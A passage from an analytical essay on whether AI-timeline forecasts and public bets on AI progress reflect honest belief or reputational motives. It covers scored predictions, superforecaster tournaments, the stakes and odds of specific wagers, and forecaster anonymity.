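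Some forecasts by company leaders are too vague to score. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic officially expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Some of Anthropic's statements imply a probability above 50%, while others use words like "could", which Redwood Research thinks might mean only about 25%. If the deadline passes without such a system, a 60% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36, much worse than the 0.06 for a 25% forecast.

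### The people accused of predicting too early

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known early forecast from people who worry about AI, and it contains enough numbers to grade. In February 2026, two of its authors calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so 12 months of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. In July they raised the figure to about 75%.

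A bid for status could produce a scenario that runs ahead of events, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had reason to expect this error anyway. They explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. By their own estimates, events would probably happen later than in the scenario.

The scenario overestimated AI's score on a test of software repairs, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

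Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated their overall grade by averaging over categories of prediction, which gave a February figure of 65%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. Their choice of the less flattering method is some evidence that they were not trying to protect their reputations, though their community may admire people who grade themselves harshly.

They have also revised their dates often. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in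 2027.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI itself. That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On this measure, the people accused of exaggerating had underestimated AI's effect. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

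A survey by AI Digest covers many more people with early timelines. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

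| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
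| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

If respondents had inflated their forecasts to fit in, most of their benchmark forecasts should have been too high, but only one clearly was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct $6.4 billion, the growth many respondents expected would have given a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

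They did greatly overestimate public concern about technology. That could come from self-importance, or from having friends who talk about AI all the time.

These results can't clear anyone of exaggerating the date of AGI, which is much harder to check than next year's benchmark scores.

### Caution about more than AI

Some of the strongest evidence that generalists were too cautious comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of those questions have now been scored. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups on four AI results. On average, superforecasters had given the four results a 9.7% chance and experts had given them 24.6%. Three of the results were benchmark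 scores, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Fear of ridicule could explain this gap, but superforecasters were also more cautious about green technology, where enthusiasm carries less stigma. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes.

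Superforecasters seem to expect less than experts from new technology in general, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Caution was often a good policy, and simply predicting that nothing would change was more accurate than the individual forecasters were. People's accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks.

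Superforecasters also disagree among themselves, which a shared fear of ridicule can't explain. In a later panel, a quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard coding test by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

AI researchers haven't been consistently cautious either. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked forecasts that 352 AI scientists made in 2016, concluded that they got the pace of progress "just right". Those forecasts were mostly about easier milestones, such as writing a high-school essay.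 Even so, if fear of ridicule made researchers cautious in 2024, it should have done so in 2016 too, when fewer people took AGI seriously.

### Too much confidence on both sides

The AI researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He usually asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how well the best AI system would do against people in a programming contest. No possible result falls inside more than half of the readers' ranges for that question, so at least half of the ranges will be wrong.

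This shows overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. If the readers had judged their uncertainty well, about 90% of their ranges would contain the result on average. Anyone could have made sure their range contained the result by answering "0% to 100%".

Carlini found his readers overconfident on every question, whether they expected AGI soon or dismissed AI as a fad. When forecasting the cost of training an AI model, those who were sure that no training run would cost more than a billion dollars gave narrower ranges than those who thought the cost might reach tens of billions.

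A narrow range can make a forecaster look knowledgeable, but Carlini published his readers' answers without names, so those readers had little reputation to gain. The results also don't fit the theory that forecasters widen their ranges to avoid standing out. Ordinary misjudgement is a simpler explanation for the narrow ranges, though some readers may have enjoyed sounding certain.

Overconfidence can also make honest opponents look insincere. If one person is almost sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2030, and another is almost sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2070, each may doubt that the other is sincere.

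### Honest ways to be too slow

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two technical mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasting the midpoint between two trends can produce a large error. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower trend would multiply it by 11 and the faster one by 42. A forecaster who takes the midpoint in doublings expects it to multiply by 22, about half the growth under the faster trend. If progress had returned to the slower trend,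 the same forecast would have been about twice too high, and critics might have called it hype.

Todd's second mistake was to misread progress at low benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another 18 months, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%.

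People can make both mistakes without an audience. Todd's account is a self-report, and a technical error is easier to admit than fear of looking gullible. But he says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved, which fits his explanation.

An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, written for Open Philanthropy, also suggests that technical mistakes matter. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and AI publications. A wish to look either sober or excited about AI should have pushed all these forecasts in the same direction.

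If nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, one person's underestimate is weak evidence of a motive. Suppose half the members of a panel lower their forecasts to look sober, and 90% of those forecasts turn out too low. If AI progress surprises most people, perhaps 75% of the honest members' forecasts turn out too low as well. Learning that a member's forecast was too low then raises the chance that she lowered it to look sober only from 50% to about 55%.

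An accurate forecast of early AGI doesn't prove that the forecaster was sincere either. If AGI arrives by 2030, Nora will look well informed, whatever her reason for publishing a 60% probability. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who had come to believe that social pressure led some forecasters to predict dates that were too late, admitted that this explanation is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

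### Who keeps score

Other scorers have reached the opposite conclusion to Todd's. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found that most were overestimates. She marked only one fully correct, a sceptical forecast by Gary Marcus. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* tracks the "loudest" public predictions. As of September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the Olympiad gold medal that superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

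The verdicts differ largely because the scorers chose different forecasts. Taylor acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Much of Todd's evidence comes from surveys and panels, which also include people who predict nothing startling. However, the organisers still choose the questions, and about half of AI Digest's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

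Grading forecasts as right or wrong also hides how close they came. One forecast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor marked it as false. OpenAI announced its solution about nine months after that deadline, so the forecast looks much closer than the researchers' median of 2054. At the end of 2025, however, the researchers' forecast would have looked wiser.

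The scorers also have positions to defend. Taylor had accused others of bias towards early dates, Todd had argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. Readers can check the scorers' arithmetic against the published forecasts, but omitted forecasts are harder to notice.

### Data that would separate motive from mistake

The most useful data would be two forecasts made by the same person on the same day, one public and one that nobody could trace to her. Suppose she gives an event a 40% chance privately and 20% publicly, and it happens. Her public forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, and her private one has a score of 0.36. Misreporting therefore accounts for 0.28 of her public score, and the other 0.36 comes from what she believed. A single event could mislead, so researchers would need to average over many.

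Researchers wouldn't need many people to detect a moderate effect. If public forecasts averaged five percentage points below private ones, and the gap had a standard deviation of 15 points across forecasters, 36 forecasters would be enough for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

Both forecasts would have to answer exactly the same question, because people contradict themselves even when their audience doesn't change. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a survey of participants taken after the tournament ended. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072.

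One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100, had the same wording in the tournament and the survey. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament, which rewarded accuracy, and 3% in the survey, which didn't. But only 34 superforecasters answered it in the tournament, while 78 did in the survey, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of a public audience.

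Private forecasts could also help explain why people in a group converge. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have persuaded one another, or they may have felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. If they had returned to their original dates on a private form, discomfort would be the better explanation.

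Researchers could use an existing panel to test whether publicity changes forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round of a panel that has begun to repeat earlier questions, starting with one about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating questions shows how people's answers change, but not why. If the organisers told a randomly chosen half of the panel that their next answers would appear under their names, any systematic difference between the two halves' answers would come from the publicity.

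## Public bets on AI and the size of the stake

A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of AGI by 2040 may face no consequences for years. A bet sets how much money she will lose if she is wrong and when she must pay, so many people who argue about AI treat a bet as better evidence of belief than an essay. But most of these bets are public, and a public bet can also win attention or show loyalty to a side.

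### A tax on bullshit

In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet one of his critics, and the *New York Times*, which ran his blog, objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). He argued that a bet costs people more when they don't mean what they say, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

Nora publishes a forecast of 60% but believes the probability is 30%. If she bets at the odds her forecast implies, she stakes $60 to win $40. Someone who believed 60% would expect to break even, but Nora expects to lose 0.7 × $60 − 0.3 × $40, or $30. In general, the expected loss is the total pot multiplied by the gap between the forecast and the belief. With the same pot, exaggerating by 5 points loses a sixth as much as exaggerating by 30. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for exaggerating by 5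 points is only a thirty-sixth as large, so a bet penalizes small exaggerations more heavily relative to large ones.

Tabarrok also suggested that newspapers bet part of a pundit's salary at the odds implied by her own forecast, with the side chosen at random so that she has no interest in the outcome. Nora's expected loss is then zero whatever she publishes, because she is as likely to gain from her exaggeration as to lose from it. Her forecast changes only the risk. With a $100 pot, her typical gain or loss is about $46 if she publishes 30% and $55 if she publishes 60%. The scheme therefore rewards honesty only in people who dislike risk. Letting an opponent choose the side would be a stricter test.

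Bryan Caplan, the economist behind the theory of rational irrationality, wrote on Econlib (2021) that bets clarify what people are claiming and raise the price of error. He also wrote that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. When someone asked why betting enthusiasts didn't bet more, he answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013).

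### Hedges, pizzas and pride

Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has long disagreed with both of them. In *Must you bet your views?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), he feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", since hundreds of readers can challenge a writer who comments on hundreds of topics. He later said that people's investment portfolios reveal their beliefs, while their bets show "personality traits and public posturing".

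In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (Smith, 2013), the economics blogger Noah Smith described betting the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, gives the stakes as one pizza dinner plus 49 times its cost. Smith had also made the opposite bet with someone else, at 25 to 1, so the bet with DeLong does not establish that he thought high inflation was at least 2% likely. If inflation passed 5%, he would collect 50 dinners and pay out 25, and if it didn't, he would break even. He says he made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse for pizza, and the second so that he could blog about it.

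People can also bet against what they hope for. A LessWrong reader recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, so that winning would console him if he had wasted years studying them. Similarly, an employee with shares in an AI company might bet against AGI as insurance while privately expecting it.

Tabarrok replied in *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that Smith's trick is rarely possible, because most bets are on things nobody else is trading. Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It) that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. Most people hardly touch their portfolios when they change their minds about the economy, but they do think about inflation when they bet on it.

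Cowen then objected that, by Caplan's own theory, people think more carefully as the stakes rise, so a bet for trivial stakes should reveal little. He compared small personal bets to sports loyalties, whose reward is pride. Tabarrok also had some evidence for his view, since small payments change what people say in surveys. But survey respondents don't announce their wagers to thousands of followers, so those results don't establish what a public bet for the same money would reveal.

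### Terms that no belief explains

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argues that people often make public bets to send a signal, and that the odds in such bets are a poor guide to what they believe. He bases this on several bets whose terms make little sense as attempts to make money.

In one public bet, a borrower takes a seven-year loan at 15% annual interest. The two sides call it a bet on AI because the borrower expects that by the time the loan is due, either the world will have ended or AI will have made repayment easy. On a loan of $1,000, she would owe 1.15⁷ × $1,000, or about $2,660. Suppose she could instead borrow from a bank at 8% and owe $1,714. She would repay neither loan if the world ended, and the bank loan would save her $946 if it survived. The bank loan is therefore the better choice however likely she thinks the end is, so no belief about AI justifies the terms of the bet.

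The lender's beliefs are also hard to infer from the bet. If he could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, he would have $1,316 after seven years, so he expects to come out ahead if he thinks the chance of being repaid is more than about 49%. He may therefore think AI doom is anything from absurd to quite likely.

Another of Erdil's examples is a bet at 1:4 that AI will bring explosive economic growth. The believer stakes $1 to win $4, so both sides would break even at a probability of 20% if a dollar were worth the same to them with or without the growth. But an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer. If it is worth a quarter as much in a world of explosive growth, the $4 prize is worth only $1 to the believer, and the break-even probability rises to 50%. A sceptic who thinks explosive growth is 45% likely can then happily bet against it, as a kind of insurance. A believer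 who accepts the bet either thinks explosive growth is more likely than not or wants something besides the money.

Erdil also mentions an author who bet that his book would change a reader's mind. The reader would pay a certain sum if it did, and the author would pay double if it didn't. The author needed a two-thirds chance of success to break even, and the reader could win by denying that he had been persuaded. Erdil thinks the author was buying access to the reader's audience. In another bet, made when a bitcoin cost about $30,000, someone agreed to pay $1 million for one 90 days later. Buying it immediately instead would have left that person about $970,000 better off, whatever happened to the price.

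The argument is most convincing for loans and bitcoin, where anyone can find a cheaper way to act on the same belief. Nobody can buy shares in a benchmark score or in the success of an AI novelist, so odd terms are harder to spot in bets on AI progress. Researchers have to check the terms and the bettors' explanations for each bet.

### Bets on AI progress

Several people have made bets on AI under their own names, with published terms. The table shows the minimum confidence each side needed to expect to break even, counting only the money and valuing it equally in every outcome.

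| Bet | Stakes | Break-even confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage $20,000, Gary Marcus $2,000 | Brundage 91%, Marcus 9% | Open |
| AI reaches no more than one of seven milestones before 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu up to $1,000, at even odds | 50% on each side | Conceded in 2023 |
| AI companies' revenue crashes by the end of 2026 | Remmelt $5,000, a trader $25,000 | Remmelt 17%, trader 83% | Remmelt can no longer win |
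| US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | Believers $60,000, sceptics $240,000 | Believers 20%, sceptics 80% | Open |
| World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | Karnofsky $1,000, Caplan $5,000 | Karnofsky 17%, Caplan 83% | Open |

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage set out the most lopsided of these bets. Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of the last three.

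An early forecast from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage should have expected to lose about $16,000. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, but they also describe the bet as a contribution to public discussion. Brundage may therefore have been extremely confident, or he may have been moderately confident and wanted to make a point.

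Marcus's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of his views, because he needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even. The post tells readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. *2025 in AI predictions* records his separate prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which is much stronger evidence of what he believed.

A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the outcome. Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September 2026, though he has an interest in a low count. OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem that month, and the judges will at least have to consider whether this meets the standard for a scientific discovery.

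Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made their 2022 offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in response to a LessWrong post. The post had given more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and had called on the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu feared a hasty response and wanted to "counterbalance this view", so they meant the offer partly to persuade.

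Besides the even bet in the table, Barnett and Besiroglu offered one running to 2030, in which a believer in fast progress would stake $3 to win $1. She would need to be 75% sure that AI would reach at least two of the milestones. Critics objected that someone could agree with the original post's 30% estimate and still refuse the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their milestones, such as high scores on mathematics tests and a robot that unloads a dishwasher, fell well short of AGI, so believers should think them far more likely than AGI. Another critic calculated that a believer who won would earn 33% over eight years, or under 4% a year, less than she might expect from an index fund. He thought the format let people with late timelines look calm and principled at little cost.

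One respondent who was ready to bet against them said the aim was "to convince people that I take my beliefs seriously", and that the money wouldn't change much. Such a bet would both express a sincere belief and serve as a signal, which Erdil's argument allows.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, less than a year after making the offer, and Besiroglu followed in December. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Past trends already pointed to a loss. Tabarrok expects the prospect of losing money to make people more careful, but Barnett did much of his careful thinking after making the offer, and he published it.

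The bet on a crash more closely matches what the bettors said they believed. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (an experienced trader, not Gary Marcus) bet on whether two of three conditions would be met: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion.

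Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and the trader put it at about 4%. That gave Remmelt an expected gain of $2,500 and the trader one of $3,800, so both had an ordinary financial reason to bet. But Remmelt also called the bet a hedge, because money would be more useful to him after a crash, when he planned to use any winnings to organise resistance to the weakened AI companies. By early 2026 both companies had passed their thresholds for the whole period, and the trader had asked for his money. Remmelt's loss is weak evidence against his broader view. He thought a crash by 2029 was likely, with investment falling while customers mostly kept paying, and a bet on revenue by the end of 2026 hardly tests that.

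A bet from August 2026 has the same odds as Erdil's growth example. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on a year of 15% growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. If both sides care only about money, and would value it a quarter as much after such growth, the believers should think the growth at least 50% likely, and the sceptics need only think it less than 50% likely. Under these assumptions, the 20% threshold implied by the 4-to-1 odds alone is too low for both sides.

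### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that everyone will die can't collect if they win, so the optimist usually pays first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes paying Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan says he sees it mainly as a bet that real rates will stay below that figure. Readers can infer from it only that he thinks repayment is reasonably likely. Yudkowsky stated a motive unrelated to profit. Caplan had won every bet he had made, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

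Greg Colbourn has accepted much more expensive terms. In 2024 an animal-welfare donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, which is a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he lent Colbourn a further $250, to be repaid as $500 by 2030, at a rate of at least 19%.

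Other EA Forum members told Colbourn he could borrow more cheaply. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. He also thought money for PauseAI would do far more good now than later. But he said his major motivation was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He wanted a larger bet than Yudkowsky's because a small one wouldn't have the same impact, and he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the risk altogether.

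Colbourn's openness makes this the clearest case of a bet made for an audience, but the bet wasn't insincere. He has said that he thinks humanity is perhaps 60% doomed, and the terms are consistent with that. The donor put the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. But the donor had calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60% of the repayment, so someone who put the risk at 35% and trusted Colbourn could have accepted it too. The bet therefore shows that the two disagree, but it isn't evidence that their estimates differ by a factor of millions.

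Caplan remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they would if they took their view seriously. One reply is that anyone who intends to repay a debt has to keep enough money to do so in case they are wrong. If Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end. Prepayment is attractive mainly to people who have money they can't easily spend now, who expect a good income later, or who don't intend to repay.

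Yudkowsky proposed another design in 2007, for two people who expect the world to end in 2020 and 2030. The one who expects the later date pays a fixed sum every year until 2020, then receives double that sum every year until 2030. This spreads the payments out but still depends on the pessimist's willingness to pay. Events that would come before a catastrophe, such as AI milestones or a moratorium on data centres, are easier to bet on because both sides would still be around to collect. But people can then disagree about how closely those events are related to the catastrophe.

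### What the size of a stake reveals

A large stake looks like strong evidence of belief. How strong it is depends on what else the bettor gains or loses. Suppose Nora stakes *s* dollars to win *g*. Let *a* be what the publicity is worth to her, win or lose, and let *e* be the cost of the embarrassment if she loses, both in dollars. Leaving aside her attitude to risk, she should accept if her probability of winning is above

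(*s* + *e* − *a*) / (*s* + *e* + *g*).

Suppose a forecaster is offered a $100 bet at even odds, and the publicity is worth $100 to her whether she wins or loses. The lowest probability of winning at which she should accept is zero, so she should accept even if she is certain to lose. With $10,000 on each side and the same publicity, the threshold is 49.5%, so her acceptance is nearly as informative about her beliefs as it would be if nobody were watching. Potential embarrassment raises the threshold. If losing a $100 bet would also do damage to her reputation that she values at $900, and she gains nothing from publicity, she should be 91% sure before she accepts. Even a very small bet can therefore be strong evidence of confidence if losing it would embarrass the bettor.

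Caplan's critics and defenders disagree about how much he has at stake in his bets. One reader on Econlib (2016) called his wagers "a pittance" compared with his salary, while another thought his real stake was his reputation. His bet with Holden Karnofsky supports the second reader. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that if either man dies before 2044, the monetary part of the bet is void, but a substitute judge will still name an official winner.

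Losing is less embarrassing in a community that admires good losers. When Barnett conceded, he congratulated his opponents, and a LessWrong user commended him for following up. In a "Bettor's Oath" published on Econlib, Caplan swore not to shame people who lose to him. Such customs encourage people to bet and to admit mistakes early. They also lower *e*, so each bet is weaker evidence of how sure the bettor was.

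Ho staked 20 times as much as MacAskill, but nobody can tell who was more committed without knowing how wealthy each is. Suppose a bettor cares about proportional changes in her wealth and has $100,000. To stake $1,000 at even odds, she needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure of winning, but to stake $50,000 she needs to be 63% sure. If she had $5 million, slightly more than 50% would be enough for the $50,000 bet too, because it would be only 1% of her wealth. Erdil worries that public betting could become a contest in which the richest person is taken most seriously and treats losses as a business expense.

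As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the accuracy of public AI bets with the size of their stakes. Too few of the bets described here have been settled to show whether the two are related. The side that expected less of AI lost both of the settled bets on AI progress, one for up to $1,000 and the other for $5,000 against $25,000. A proper comparison would also have to account for the odds and each bettor's wealth.

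Caplan's record is the best-known evidence that bettors have good judgement. He reported on Econlib that he had won all 20 of the bets that had come due. If every bet were a coin toss, the chance of that would be about one in a million. But a person who accepts only bets that he is 95% likely to win has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row. One reader objected that Caplan usually bets on things staying much as they are and finds people who will give him even odds. Winning that way mostly takes skill in choosing opponents.

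A perfect record also creates a reputational motive to refuse good bets. A bet with a 30% chance of winning $10 for every dollar staked gains $2.30 per dollar on average, but the bettor will probably lose, so someone who cares about his unbroken run should refuse it. Counting wins favours people who bet on the status quo, which in AI usually means betting against dramatic change. Caplan hasn't always made safe bets, however. In *AI Bet!*, he staked $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest economics midterms by January 2029. He has since conceded, in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, that his opponent, Barnett, "seems likely to beat me".

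### Stakes that go to charity

Some bettors give the stakes to charity, which makes the bet look less greedy but also changes how much they stand to lose. Marcus and Brundage have both pledged to donate their full stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Suppose Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway, and thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and winning would gain him $1,000. He would still need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even, but his stake is half what it appears to be. If he valued both charities equally, only his reputation would be at stake.

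Long Bets, a site for public wagers on the distant future, holds the stakes in a fund and pays them to the winner's chosen charity. Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that every bet there is at even odds, so the site can record a disagreement only when the two people's probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%. Two people who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10% and 45% disagree a great deal, but both would want to bet against it.

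### Refusing to bet

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no answer. Musk could easily afford to lose, so he probably wasn't worried about the money. He may not have wanted to give a critic publicity, or he may ignore such challenges. Marcus could point to Musk's silence without risking anything.

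A public offer to bet attracts attention on the day it appears, but the person making it risks no money unless somebody accepts and the two agree on terms. The programmer Victor Taelin, for example, said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his project would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant, and the prediction failed.

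People may also refuse bets for reasons other than doubt. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted betting for decades, lists several in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias. Offering a bet can seem confrontational, impulsive or greedy, and it favours people with more money in a conversation where wealth isn't supposed to matter. A junior researcher who turns down a bet with a senior colleague may be avoiding all of this. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepts much of Cowen's case but thinks a refusal still carries some information, because someone who expects to win should often accept these drawbacks. He also warns that pressure to bet probably pushes people towards conventional views, because nobody challenges those.

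The hardest people to interpret are those who will bet, but only on something much weaker than their forecast. An EA Forum user criticised a writer whose scenario had superintelligence arriving by April 2028, but who would bet only that US output would grow by 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The critic allowed three explanations: the writer was extremely cautious with money, did not believe the scenario, or had fine print that made the real forecast much less dramatic. A fourth explanation follows from Erdil's arithmetic. Someone who sincerely expects AI to make everyone rich has little use for winnings that arrive only afterwards, so she should want generous terms before she bets on it.

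## Anonymity, real money and private elicitation

Someone who announces a bet puts both her money and her name behind a forecast, so it is hard to tell which shaped it. People who run surveys, markets and contests can separate the two by hiding names, raising the stakes, collecting answers in private or changing how they award prizes. Each of these designs weakens some motives but not others, and several give forecasters new reasons to misreport.

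### Hiding the forecaster's name

Anonymity should weaken reputational motives, because a forecast can't impress anyone if nobody knows who made it. It should weaken expressive motives much less, since they seem to have shaped answers in Bullock and colleagues' surveys even in private.

Most forecasting sites allow pseudonyms, which offer weaker protection than full anonymity. A username that lasts for years acquires a track record and a following, so its owner has a reputation to protect even if nobody knows her legal name. She can also choose to reveal her identity later. If she enters ten contests under ten names and has a 10% chance of winning each, she has a 65% chance of at least one win to put on her résumé, and she never has to mention the other contests. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can choose which results to publicise, so the risk of a bad result does little to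 discourage gambling.

Their remedy is to keep winners anonymous, though they expect organisers would have to pay more to make up for the lost prestige. The remedy works only if a winner can't prove that she won. If an organiser publishes the winning forecasts without a name, a winner who kept a dated copy of hers can easily prove it.

Anonymity also lets one person pose as several people. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself. Any score that compares her with other users then improves, although her forecasts are no better. An organiser can prevent this by checking users' identities without publishing them.

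There is little direct evidence that hiding names makes forecasts more honest. Economists in anonymous surveys often submit the numbers they have already published, and nobody seems to have run an experiment naming some AI forecasters and keeping others anonymous.

### Anonymous bets on AI releases

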